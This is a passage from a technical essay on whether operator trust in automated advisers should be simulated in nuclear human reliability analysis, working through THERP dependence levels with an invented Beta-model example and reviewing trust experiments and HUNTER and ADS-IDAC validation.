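The paper's case study tested the time and workload estimates, but the paper reports no trial in which operators worked under the gate. It lists three graduate students as participants in one place and six in another. Six fits better with the reported 20 to 40 minutes per participant and about three hours of data in total. The predicted times matched the participants' recorded cursor movements, and the workload estimates agreed with their questionnaires. These results are only preliminary evidence for experienced operators in a real emergency.

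Yamani and colleagues deal with trust directly, but they review the literature to guide a later model and do not simulate anything. They found 41 papers: 21 on the trustworthiness of the system, nine on its performance, six on perceived risk and five on the operator's skill. They adopt a general formula by Stanton and Jensen:

T(u, s, a) = f(UTP(u), PST(u, s, a))

T is user u's trust in a system with characteristics s in context a. UTP is the user's general potential to trust, and PST is how trustworthy the system seems to that user. The function f is still unknown. The formula also has no term for time, so a modeller would have to let PST change after each recommendation to represent the night shift.

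Yamani and colleagues suggest that s could be the sum of six attributes from a benchmark of language models, including safety, robustness, fairness and privacy, with weights that researchers have yet to find. A plain sum would be a poor choice for a control room, because a high score for privacy could offset a low one for robustness.

The effect of risk would also be hard to model because the evidence is mixed. Yamani and colleagues cite studies in which high risk made people rely on automation more than on human teammates, or spend longer verifying its answers, and other studies in which risk reduced both trust and use. Until researchers know which effect applies to reactor operators, a simulation would have to try both. The team was running experiments on colour-coded confidence levels and comparing students with laboratory staff.

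Another paper from Idaho National Laboratory, *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information*, suggests a way to measure such effects. Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones from how willing they are to accept answers in general. Suppose one operator accepts 95% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, and another accepts 80% and 15%. They are about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, with both scoring about 1.9 on the theory's standard measure of discrimination, but the first accepts advice more readily. A loss of trust should move an operator from the first pattern towards the second, whereas a better display should improve discrimination. A modeller with both measurements could add trust to a simulation without counting the quality of the interface twice.

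## What a changing trust value adds to the numbers

A trust state is worth adding to a simulation only if it changes the probabilities that go into a risk assessment. The following example uses only invented numbers and is small enough to check by hand.

In this example, an adviser makes eight recommendations during one event. The operator's trust is a ÷ (a + b), as in Guo and Yang's Beta model, with a = 6 and b = 4 at the start. Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure that the operator notices adds 3 to b. The probability that the operator follows a recommendation without checking it equals the operator's trust. Otherwise, the operator checks it, which always exposes wrong advice. If the operator doesn't check wrong advice, the error goes unnoticed and counts as a success. Trust therefore equals the human error probability (HEP) for following a wrong recommendation.

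### One wrong recommendation

If the adviser has been right so far, trust rises as follows.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.750 | 0.765 |

The operator follows a wrong recommendation with a probability of 0.60 if it comes at step 1 and 0.765 if it comes at step 8. A single worksheet value cannot represent that difference. However, if the error is equally likely at any step, the average of the eight values, 0.695, gives exactly the right overall probability.

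The average misleads only when the timing of the error affects the harm. Suppose a wrong recommendation at step 1 is harmless because the operator has half an hour to reverse it, but one at step 8 damages the reactor. The worksheet value of 0.695 is then 9% too low, which is a small error by the standards of HRA. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP handbook, gives upper bounds on HEPs that are typically 3 or 10 times the central estimate. The difference looks larger to a designer who wants operators to catch errors, because the operator catches 40% of errors at step 1 and 24% at step 8.

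### Two wrong recommendations

Suppose the adviser is wrong at steps 3 and 8. The operator follows the error at step 3 with probability 0.667. The outcome at step 8 depends on whether the operator noticed the error at step 3.

- If the error at step 3 went unnoticed, a is 13 and b is 4, so trust is 13 ÷ 17, or 0.765.
- If the operator noticed it, a is 12 and b is 7, so trust is 12 ÷ 19, or 0.632.

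The operator's overall probability of following the error at step 8 is 0.667 × 0.765 + 0.333 × 0.632, or 0.720. The probability of following both errors is 0.510. An analyst who treated the two responses as independent would get 0.667 × 0.720, or 0.480.

THERP's moderate dependence level raises 0.720 to 0.760, close to the simulated 0.765. An analyst who chose that level would have little reason to run a simulation.

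Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, provide a more exact comparison. They rewrite THERP's five equations as one, in which the degree of dependence can take any value from 0 to 100%. Low dependence is 5%, moderate is 14.3% and high is 50%. Solved for the degree, their equation is:

Degree of dependence = (C − P) ÷ (1 − P)

C is the probability of the second failure given the first, and P is its probability without dependence. With C = 0.765 and P = 0.720, the degree of dependence is 15.9%, slightly above moderate.

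The 0.720 used for P is an average that already includes operators who noticed the first error, and an analyst would need the simulation to know that value. Someone scoring step 8 alone, after seven apparently correct recommendations, would get 0.765. Applying moderate dependence to that gives 0.798, which is too high.

*A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events* (Boring, 2015) describes the dependence in most HRA methods as the notion that error begets error. In this example, the dependence arises because operators who catch the error at step 3 become warier. The error doesn't make operators more trusting than seven correct recommendations would have.

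In the guidance for the NRC's newer approach, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. By that rule, an analyst who starts from 0.765 should add nothing, and so gets the right probability of following both errors. But they also explain that current practice does not lower an HEP when an earlier human action succeeded. The analyst would therefore keep 0.765 for an operator who caught the error at step 3, although the simulated value is 0.632.

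Kichline and colleagues also treat a relevant success between two failures as breaking the dependence, but they exclude successes that would not help to correct a mistaken view of the situation. In steps 4 to 7, the operator correctly handles four correct recommendations, and each success raises the operator's trust by about two points. To exclude them, an analyst would have to recognise that these successes make the next error more likely.

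THERP would have trouble with a third error because Swain and Guttmann simplify the calculation by attributing all dependence to the task immediately before. If the adviser is also wrong at step 5 and the operator follows that error, their calculation for step 8 would ignore what happened at step 3. In the simulation, the probability at step 8 still depends on step 3. It is 0.765 if the operator missed the error there and 0.632 if the operator caught it.

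### How strongly operators react to an error

The close match with moderate dependence comes partly from the invented failure weight of 3. If each noticed failure adds 10 to b instead of 3, an operator who catches the error at step 3 has trust of 12 ÷ 26, or 0.462, at step 8. The overall probability of following the error at step 8 falls to 0.664, while the probability for an operator who missed the error at step 3 stays at 0.765.

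Moderate dependence now gives 0.712, which is too low, and high dependence gives 0.832, which is too high. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher level when in doubt, so an analyst who follows this advice would overestimate the risk. The simulated degree of dependence is 30%, about midway between the two levels.

The participants in the picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues reacted less strongly. Starting the model at a = 12 and b = 8, with a failure weight of 1.5, gives trust changes of about the size reported in that experiment: a noticed error at step 3 lowers trust by 4.1 points, and a success there raises it by 1.6. The probability of following the error at step 8 is then 0.704 after an unnoticed error and 0.686 overall. Low dependence, the lowest level above zero, gives 0.702, so learning during the event would justify only that level if reactor operators reacted as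 mildly as those participants.

### Lasting differences between operators

So far, every operator in the example has started with the same trust. Suppose instead that half start with a = 9 and b = 1, and half with a = 3 and b = 7. Average starting trust is still 0.60, and the failure weight is still 3. At step 3, the probability of following the error is 0.917 for the trusting group and 0.417 for the wary group, so the average is still 0.667.

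An operator who followed the error at step 3 probably belongs to the trusting group. The probability is 0.917 ÷ (0.917 + 0.417), or 0.69. At step 8, trusting operators who missed the first error have trust of 0.941, and wary ones have trust of 0.588. The probability that an operator who followed the error at step 3 also follows the one at step 8 is therefore:

0.69 × 0.941 + 0.31 × 0.588 = 0.83

The overall probability at step 8 is 0.725, so the degree of dependence is 38.5%. Most of this comes from differences between people, since the degree would still be 37.5% if the two groups' trust stayed at 0.9 and 0.3.

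| Operators | Follow error at step 3 | Follow error at step 8 after following step 3 | Follow error at step 8 overall | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All start at 6 and 4; failure weight 3 | 0.667 | 0.765 | 0.720 | 15.9% |
| All start at 6 and 4; failure weight 10 | 0.667 | 0.765 | 0.664 | 30.0% |
| All start at 12 and 8; failure weight 1.5 | 0.636 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 5.7% |
| Half start at 9 and 1, half at 3 and 7; failure weight 3 | 0.667 | 0.831 | 0.725 | 38.5% |
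| Trust fixed at 0.9 for half and 0.3 for half | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 37.5% |

I think the last row is the best argument for the worksheet, because dependence is strong there even though trust doesn't change during the event. An analyst could survey or observe crews beforehand, estimate how much they differ, and choose a dependence level from that.

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, separate these two sources of dependence. In what they call static causal dependence, both actions share an underlying factor and the first failure is evidence about that factor, as in the calculation for the two groups of operators. In dynamic causal dependence, the first outcome changes the conditions for the next action, through learning in this example and through lingering stress in HUNTER.

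Cheng and colleagues' case study shows how weak the evidence from one outcome can be. Operators in a station blackout communicate a procedure successfully and then have to open valves by hand. The success slightly lowers the estimated chances of stress and poor teamwork, which lowers the HEP for choosing the wrong valve by about 2%. Even this is an overestimate, because they apply Bayes' rule as if the probability of success had been 1, when their figures imply 0.987. With the correction, the chance of poor teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not to 0.430. Success was at least 96% likely whatever the conditions, so observing it barely changes the estimates. An operator's response to wrong advice is much stronger evidence if trusting operators follow it 92% of the time and wary ones 42%.

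Swain and Guttmann recognised the same two types of dependence and included a person's attitude among the shared causes. They did not find the distinction very useful, since an analyst can put both types into a single level, but it matters to someone who wants to reduce the risk. If every operator who followed the error at step 3 found out before step 8, the dependence due to learning would disappear. In the group with mixed starting trust, the degree of dependence would fall from 38.5% to 16.1%. The rest would remain because the operators would still differ. Reducing that would take something like a rule that everyone must check certain recommendations.

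### Testing the example's assumptions

The example makes two major simplifying assumptions, that unnoticed errors count as successes and that trust equals the probability of reliance. The table shows the effect of changing one or the other in the original version, where every operator starts at 6 and 4 and the failure weight is 3.

| Change | Follow error at step 3 | Follow error at step 8 after following step 3 | Follow error at step 8 overall | Degree of dependence |
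|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those who follow the error at step 3 discover it before step 8 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.676 | 6.8% |
| All of them discover it | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0% |
| All of them discover it and lose more trust than those who caught it | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.611 | −2.7% |
| Advice that the operator does not check leaves trust unchanged | 0.628 | 0.670 | 0.626 | 11.8% |
| Reliance follows Gao and Lee's curve | 0.691 | 0.787 | 0.745 | 16.5% |
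| Each operator has a fixed personal cutoff | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 100% |

An operator who stops a pump that the reactor needs will often see the water level fall. The first three rows show that this feedback can remove or reverse the dependence between following the first error and following the second. The third row represents the outcome bias that Yang and colleagues found by giving a failure a weight of 4 for operators who followed the error and 3 for those who caught it. Following the first error then makes following the second slightly less likely. Swain and Guttmann call this negative dependence and leave it out of their model because they consider it rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a plant. An analyst using THERP could at best choose zero dependence, which is nearly right here.

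In the fourth row, trust changes only when operators check the advice, so it grows more slowly. Operators are about equally likely to follow wrong advice at step 3 and step 8, so a single worksheet value would be accurate for both. The dependence remains but falls to between THERP's low and moderate levels.

**Trust and reliance.** The row for Gao and Lee's S-shaped curve assumes self-confidence of 0.60. Replacing the simple rule with the curve raises the probabilities slightly but hardly affects the degree of dependence, so the curve's shape matters little, at least at these levels of trust.

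The last row is more worrying. The original rule has the operator make a fresh random choice at every recommendation, but here each operator always acts without checking when trust exceeds a personal cutoff. The cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two-thirds of operators still follow the recommendation at a trust of 0.667. Those who follow the error at step 3 all have cutoffs below 0.667, so they also follow the error at step 8, when their trust is 0.765. The operators who catch the error at step 3 catch the later one too.

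An experiment that measured only how often people follow advice at each level of trust could not distinguish random choices from fixed cutoffs, yet the conditional probability is 0.765 if choices are random and 1 if cutoffs are fixed. Real operators probably fall between the two. Gao and Lee observed that past use of automation helps to predict its next use, which suggests that people are more consistent than they would be if they chose at random.

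### Choosing a dependence level

An analyst can come close to most of these results by choosing the right dependence level on a worksheet. The simulation can justify that choice only if the modeller knows the simulation's parameters: how much starting trust varies between operators, how heavily they weigh a failure, how often they discover that advice they followed was wrong, and how consistent their choices are. Plausible settings produce degrees of dependence from slightly below zero to 100%, and without that information the simulation is no basis for choosing among them.

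Swain and Guttmann prefer to calculate conditional probabilities directly from data when data are available, which would avoid the need for a trust model. They also estimate some by judgment. In one example, a technician sets up test equipment incorrectly and then starts adjusting three instruments to match it. They estimate that the technician will become suspicious 90% of the time when the second instrument also needs adjusting, and they represent this change in trust during the task with one branch on a diagram.

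Yang and Park try to obtain such numbers from experiments. They count how often student operators who failed one step in a simulated reactor startup also failed a later one. For eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. They acknowledge that these estimates are preliminary, and the estimates rest on very few failures. For one pair, four of 12 students failed the earlier action, and one of the four also failed the later one, which gives a degree of 25%. If one more of those four had failed the later action, the degree would have been 50%.

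They also had to assume the probability of failure without dependence, and used SPAR-H's nominal 0.001. That value would not work for automated advice, because operators may follow wrong advice more than half the time even without dependence. An experimenter would need to observe how often crews follow the later wrong advice overall.

The number of crews needed is a further obstacle. If the true probabilities are 0.765 and 0.720, as in the original example, and the experimenter already knows the 0.720, then with ten operators who followed the first error, the standard error of the estimated degree of dependence is 48 percentage points. With 100 it is still 15 points, about the size of the degree itself.

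## How fast trust changes, and whether one event is long enough

In the worked example, an operator who catches the wrong recommendation at step 3 immediately loses 13 points of trust. Simulating trust is worth the effort only if real operators' trust changes by about that much during an event. If trust takes months to form and hardly changes in half an hour, an analyst can score it once beforehand with little loss of accuracy.

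### Trust that forms before the event

An operator in a real plant would first use the adviser in training and then on hundreds of ordinary shifts. When the feedwater pumps stop, ten more recommendations add little to that experience. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports a field study in which Kahr and colleagues found that logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections. Their long-term trust seemed to depend on the system's transparency and consistency as well as its performance. An analyst could assess all three before an event.

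The 53-person study in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* also suggests that trust is mostly settled in advance. Participants completed five sessions with two days between them. In each session, they decided whether each of 30 images showed a soldier. They had 30 seconds for a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation for five seconds, and then had ten seconds for a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images.

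The next day, every participant saw their ranking against the others. One group also received scores for their own decisions, the AI's decisions and the final decisions. Another also received six of the images with the correct answers and the AI's explanations. The third group received only the ranking.

The researchers compared six machine-learning models, and the best was a decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. It explained 64.9% of the variance in trust ratings not used to train it, with a typical error of 0.72 points. The researchers then added running totals of past feedback, disagreements and acceptances, which raised the variance explained to 69.9%. They removed one variable at a time from this version to see which ones mattered.

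| Variable removed | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 69.9% |
| Initial trust | 52.0% |
| Participant's identity | 60.7% |
| How often the participant's answer matched the AI's | 67.7% |
| Type of feedback | 67.8% |
| Time of measurement | 69.2% |
| Running difference between the AI's errors and the participant's | 70.4% |

Who the participants were and how much they trusted the AI at the start mattered far more than anything that happened later. Removing the last variable in the table slightly improved the model, as did removing a similar total for the second group's feedback. Without these two variables, the model explained 70.4% of the variance, with an error of 0.65.

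The researchers discarded the first session because trust ratings varied much more in it than in later sessions, but a crew with a new adviser would be in that early phase. The model also took each participant's identity as an input, which helps only if it has been trained on that person's other ratings, so it would probably be less accurate for a crew whose ratings were not in its training data. Participants received no feedback until the next day, so they had little reason to change their trust during a session.

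### Ninety minutes in a driving simulator

Trust fell much faster in an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where people could watch the automation fail. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 72 volunteers to supervise a simulated self-driving car and take over if something went wrong. One of the researchers, Mosleh, had helped develop IDAC. The team discarded sessions in which the simulation malfunctioned and analysed data from 50 people aged 19 to 39.

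Each person did four drives of about five minutes. The car normally stayed at least seven seconds from a collision with the car ahead. At a random moment between the second and fourth minutes of every drive, the program cut this to 3.5 seconds, so the car started tailgating. In two of the drives, the driver got a message to brake when the time to collision fell below five seconds. In the other two, the driver had to notice the problem unaided. One drive of each kind was in light traffic and one in heavy traffic, and the order of the four drives was random.

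After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decision, and how trustworthy it was. The table shows the averages.

| | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4.96 | 4.35 |
| No warning | 3.89 | 3.89 |

The warning had the largest effect. Its partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.375, compared with 0.086 for traffic. Heavy traffic lowered trust only when there was a warning. In light traffic, the warning changed trust by 1.07 points, almost as much as trust typically varied between drivers in the same condition (a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.2 points).

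The car made the same mistake in all four drives, so a model that only counts failures, such as Guo and Yang's Beta model, would lower trust equally after each kind of drive. A modeller would also have to include whether the automation alerts the operator to the problem. However, an analyst knows before an event whether an adviser gives warnings, and could score that on a worksheet.

Before the first drive and after the last, participants answered a survey of 12 questions about automated driving in general. This survey is better evidence that trust changes with experience.

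| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would feel safe in an automated vehicle | 74% | 28% |
| Automated driving is safer than manual driving | 58% | 24% |
| Would always rather keep manual control | 50% | 66% |
| Strongly agree they would hand over the driving when tired | 22% | 6% |

Answers to 10 of the 12 questions changed significantly, though two of those changes had an effect size of about zero. The largest effects were for whether automated driving is safer than manual driving (r = −0.74) and whether participants would trust the system's decisions (r = −0.73). The rise in preference for manual control was not significant. A statistical model of all the answers implies that the odds of giving a higher rating fell by about 65%, a drop nearly twice the standard deviation of the differences between drivers. This comparison is rough, because some questions measure trust and others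 distrust, and the paper does not mention reversing any of the scores.

Correa-Jullian and colleagues conclude that models of driving risk should treat trust as a measurable PSF that changes with experience. They also recommend dividing trust into parts, because opinions of the car's abilities fell sharply while the general preference for manual control hardly changed.

The experiment does not establish how much one error reduces trust. Participants saw four failures in about 20 minutes of driving, and the paper does not compare trust after the first drive with trust after the fourth. No group drove without failures, so some of the decline may come from the simulator itself. The paper also reports only what participants said about their trust. Correa-Jullian and colleagues plan to add reaction times and crash rates, which would show whether drivers who lost trust took over sooner.

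### The first failure after a good record

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured both trust in an automated aid and checking of its diagnoses, in a task closer to a control room. In the second experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. The aid diagnosed each fault and repaired it if the student approved. The students had practised finding faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses.

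Half of the students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start, and the other half did not. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row before making a wrong diagnosis at the end. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen an error | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 20.4% |
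| Had seen an error at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 4.5% |

Seeing one error cut the rate by more than three-quarters. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make students more careless. Students who had seen no error reported growing trust over the first three half-hour blocks, but their trust fell sharply at the first error, to slightly below its starting level.

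This result supports the worksheet. An analyst could ask whether the crew has ever seen the adviser make a mistake and, if not, multiply the HEP by about 4.5. The multiplier is rough because it depends on only 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis. In the worked example, operators follow more wrong advice as the adviser's good record lengthens, but that did not happen here.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, report the same experiment and estimate that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the trust lost to one early error. The invented weights in the earlier Beta example required 12. But the students who had seen an early error kept checking as their trust recovered. On average, they looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the other students. A simulation in which checking depends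 only on current trust would wrongly show these students checking less as their trust recovered.

Some students followed a wrong diagnosis even after checking it fully. Five of the 11 students who did so had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. In the first experiment in the 2012 paper, 18 of 42 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis after two hours of reliable advice, and 11 of those 18 had looked at all the necessary readings. A modeller should therefore not assume, as the worked example does, that every check exposes a bad sensor.

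In another Berlin experiment, students' behaviour changed a great deal during one session. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 students supervise a version of the same system for 100 minutes. The aid failed to report two of the 14 faults. Among students who had only been warned about such failures, 80% overlooked the first unreported fault and 22% overlooked the second. Each group had only about ten students.

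On the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Students who had met unreported faults in training did no better than the rest, so what they had learned about the aid's alarms did not carry over to its diagnoses. In the night-shift scene, an operator who has caught the adviser failing to raise an alarm might likewise still accept its next diagnosis.

Reichenbach and colleagues report that between 20% and 75% of participants in this series of studies followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis after a period of reliable use. The starting HEP is therefore about as uncertain as the effect of seeing an error.

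Some professionals keep using automation while it is failing. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which people could hand part of a simple computer task to automation. Undergraduates did not use the automation any less after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

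### Ratings that do not move

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examine how often people change their opinion of an AI at all. They reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people, who each did ten trials in grammar, ten in travel planning and ten in answering questions about images. On each trial, participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, found out whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

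The rating did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%. Overall, ratings moved about half as far (0.49) as they should have under a Bayesian calculation. When Biswas and colleagues counted only the ratings that moved, the ratio was 0.95. They warn that this higher ratio describes a selected set of trials and does not show that people learn almost perfectly.

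Surprise was the best predictor of a change in the rating. For someone who thinks the AI is 80% likely to be right, an error differs from their expectation by 80 points and a success by 20. The researchers' estimates imply that the odds of changing the rating are about 2.2 times higher after the error. When ratings change, an error leaves them about 19 points lower than a success would. Ratings also changed slightly more often in the first three trials of a task (36% to 37%) than later (29% to 33%).

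Some participants never changed their rating in 30 trials, although the feedback they saw was as surprising as everyone else's. By the end, their ratings were on average 29.5 points from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others. Questionnaires about general trust in automation and knowledge of AI did not predict whose ratings would stay the same.

A belief may change even when its rating does not. Participants may have rounded to the nearest ten, changed their belief too little to report it, or grown tired of moving the slider. Biswas and colleagues therefore make claims only about the ratings.

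If the flat ratings reflect people's beliefs, an update rule that moves every operator's trust a little is wrong for most of them. A modeller could add a probability that an operator's trust does not respond. In the worked example, if half of the operators who catch the error at step 3 keep their trust unchanged, average trust at step 8 among those who caught it is 0.69 instead of 0.63. The degree of dependence drops from 15.9% to 9.5%, which is between THERP's low and moderate levels. Because trust changes less during the event, the simulation adds less to what a static worksheet would give.

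### Finding out too late

Participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues learned at once whether the AI was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows how much this feedback matters. In its first experiment, students discussed each reasoning question with an AI assistant for a little over a minute and then saw the correct answer. When a consistently wrong assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For a consistently right assistant, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. When students did not see the correct answers, they could not tell the two assistants apart, and the wrong one persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%.

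Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes a study in which learning whether an AI's predictions were right affected trust more than understanding how the AI made them. A plant could therefore put a lot of effort into explaining its adviser and still leave crews unable to judge it.

Operators in an emergency often do not get this feedback. The plant may respond slowly, or the crew may have taken three other actions at the same time that could each explain what happened. If an operator delays starting a pump on the adviser's recommendation and the water level recovers anyway, the advice may have been good or the crew may have been lucky. They may not find out which until the review after the event. The researchers who ran the 53-person study make the same point about military work, where crews rarely know the truth during a mission but hold a debriefing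 afterwards.

In the night-shift scene, the recommendations are three minutes apart, so the seventh comes 18 minutes after the first. If the falling water level exposes the error in the seventh five minutes later, the operator knows about it before the ninth. If the error takes more than nine minutes to show, the tenth recommendation has already passed and the discovery cannot affect any decision in the event. The extra loss of trust that Yang and colleagues measured after a bad outcome also depends on the operator knowing the outcome.

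An operator who checks a recommendation gets feedback within three minutes, regardless of how the plant behaves. In a simulation, how long an operator takes to discover an error should therefore depend on whether they checked.

### Which events need a simulation

| Feature of the event | One value is enough | Simulating trust may help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | One or two | Many, with important ones late in the event |
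| Evidence of an error | Appears after the event | Appears within minutes |
| Crew's experience | Long, and includes mistakes by the adviser | Short, or no mistakes so far |
| Likely errors | One isolated mistake | Several, from the same faulty source |

A single low trust value can also be suitable if a crew's experience with the automation has been bad enough. *Most people don't trust automation*, an undated Dalhousie University blog post, describes automation that improved from 50% to 100% reliable over 300 trials while users' trust kept falling. Most update rules predict that trust would recover. The researchers suggest that users decided early that the recommendations were not worth considering. An analyst assessing a plant whose automated adviser was unreliable at first could reasonably assume that operators would keep ignoring it throughout an event.

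Training may be an easier way to change the starting value than waiting for a real mistake. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people track ships with an AI's help and at first required them to use it often. Once participants could choose whether to use it, they used it less than before but did better than on trials without it. An analyst could record such training on a worksheet.

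Some events need a simulation, but not one that tracks trust. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, concludes that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. If alarms fill the screens for ten minutes and then stop, an operator may check the advice little at first and more later, while trusting the adviser equally throughout. HUNTER already links plant conditions to workload, so it could represent this if a modeller let workload affect the choice to check.

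The night-shift scene has many recommendations and may have quick feedback, which both favor simulating trust, but the three recommendations after the error are all correct. The operator's lower trust can therefore only cause unnecessary checks or rejected advice. If the operator's trust is the probability of acting without checking, the Beta model's earlier values give about a minute and a half of extra checking across the three recommendations. That would rarely matter in a half-hour event. The drop in trust would matter much more if the failed sensor also made the ninth recommendation wrong, because an operator who had already discovered the fault would be more likely to check it.

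## Whether a simulated operator can be validated

An analyst who wants to replace a worksheet with a simulated operator needs evidence that the simulation predicts what crews do, and does so better than the worksheet. Reproducing the behaviour of crews the modeller has already watched is weak evidence, because a modeller can adjust a flexible program until it fits. Predicting a different event in advance is much stronger. The prediction also has to be about the behaviour the analyst cares about, since a model could accurately predict how long crews take but not whether they check advice.

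### HUNTER's task times

The main comparison of HUNTER with real crews uses a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor water leaks into the steam system. The data come from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, where 14 licensed crews worked through two versions of the accident on a full-scale simulator. In the base version, the usual signs of the leak appear almost at once. The complex version adds the steam line break and failed radiation indicators that hid the leak in Diaconeasa and Mosleh's simulation. *Software Implementation and Demonstration of the Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology* (Boring, Ulrich and colleagues, 2022) gives the crews' average times for three tasks.

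| Task | Base version | Complex version | Complex ÷ base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator | 970 s | 1,614 s | 1.66 |
| Cool the reactor | 512 s | 400 s | 0.78 |
| Lower the reactor's pressure | 441 s | 350 s | 0.79 |

Boring and colleagues modelled the first task. For the complex version, they multiplied the time of every elementary task by 1.664, the ratio in the first row. This guaranteed that the simulated complex version would take about 1.66 times as long as the simulated base version, so the agreement with that ratio is not evidence that HUNTER can predict the effect of complexity.

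The base version is a better test, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers had used data from tube rupture runs in Idaho National Laboratory's own simulator to build the GOMS-HRA times, so the base version does not test the model on a new type of accident. HUNTER's run also covers only the first part of the task, identifying the leak, whereas the Halden times include isolating the steam generator. A HUNTER time that matched the crews' 970 seconds would therefore be too long.

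The other two rows show that a multiplier can transfer badly from one task to another. Applying 1.664 to cooling the reactor would predict 852 seconds for the complex version, more than twice what the crews took. Crews were slower on the base version partly because some accidentally triggered an automatic isolation of the steam lines and lost time recovering. Boring and colleagues treat their multiplier as specific to the task it came from and accept that it may not hold elsewhere. An analyst predicting an event that no crew has faced would not know which multiplier to use.

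The spread of times matters as much as the average. Suppose a task consists of 40 indicator checks, and a program draws each check's time independently, using GOMS-HRA's average of 24.5 seconds and standard deviation of 6.8. Its total time averages 980 seconds, close to the crews' average, but 95% of runs fall between about 895 and 1,065 seconds. The real crews took between 623 and 1,312 seconds, presumably because a slow crew tends to be slow at every step. The program would almost never exceed the 20-minute limit that Halden set for this task, but the slowest real crew exceeded it by nearly two minutes.

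Time is still worth testing, because half of the crews missed a 25-minute limit in the complex version.

*Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2024) extends the timing work to EMRALD-HUNTER, the version inside a risk assessment program. Park and colleagues modelled three human failure events in an extended loss of alternating current power, updated the elementary task times with experimental data, and compared the time each event would require. They had to assume the times for actions out in the plant. Like the tube rupture comparison, this benchmark concerns durations.

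Neither exercise tests decisions about advice. An operator in the night-shift scene who checks any three of the ten recommendations spends nine minutes checking. A model could predict that time perfectly and still be wrong about whether the operator checks the seventh recommendation, which is the one that matters.

### ADS-IDAC's predictions before the data

In a harder test of ADS-IDAC, Coyne used it to predict how crews would handle a complete loss of feedwater, after calibrating it on Halden's data from a different accident, a tube rupture. He sent his predictions to the study's organisers before he examined the simulator logs.

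In this accident, the crew's last resort is feed and bleed, which means injecting water into the reactor and releasing it through relief valves. The procedure calls for it when the water level in two steam generators falls below 12%. Coyne correctly predicted that some crews would shut the reactor down early by hand, some would start feed and bleed before they had to, and some would not open enough relief valves. The model also reproduced a finding from the real crews, that shutting the reactor down eight seconds earlier gave about eight more minutes before feed and bleed became necessary. This supports coupling a simulated operator to a plant model, because a worksheet would treat shutting down the reactor separately from starting feed and bleed.

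The timing was much less accurate. Coyne expected crews to begin the procedure for lost cooling after a fixed minimum time plus a variable delay averaging about 180 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 105. The delay distribution he later fitted to the base version's logs averages about 395 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 440. Some errors came from the plant model. Its level gauge reached 12% about ten minutes before Halden's did, so a simulated crew that followed the same rule as a real one acted at a very different time.

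Coyne correctly predicted that some crews would stop the reactor coolant pumps late, but was wrong about why. Coyne expected them to skip the relevant step, but the several crews that were late had started the procedure late and had not skipped the step. A plant that acted on the prediction might have rewritten the step, which would not have helped.

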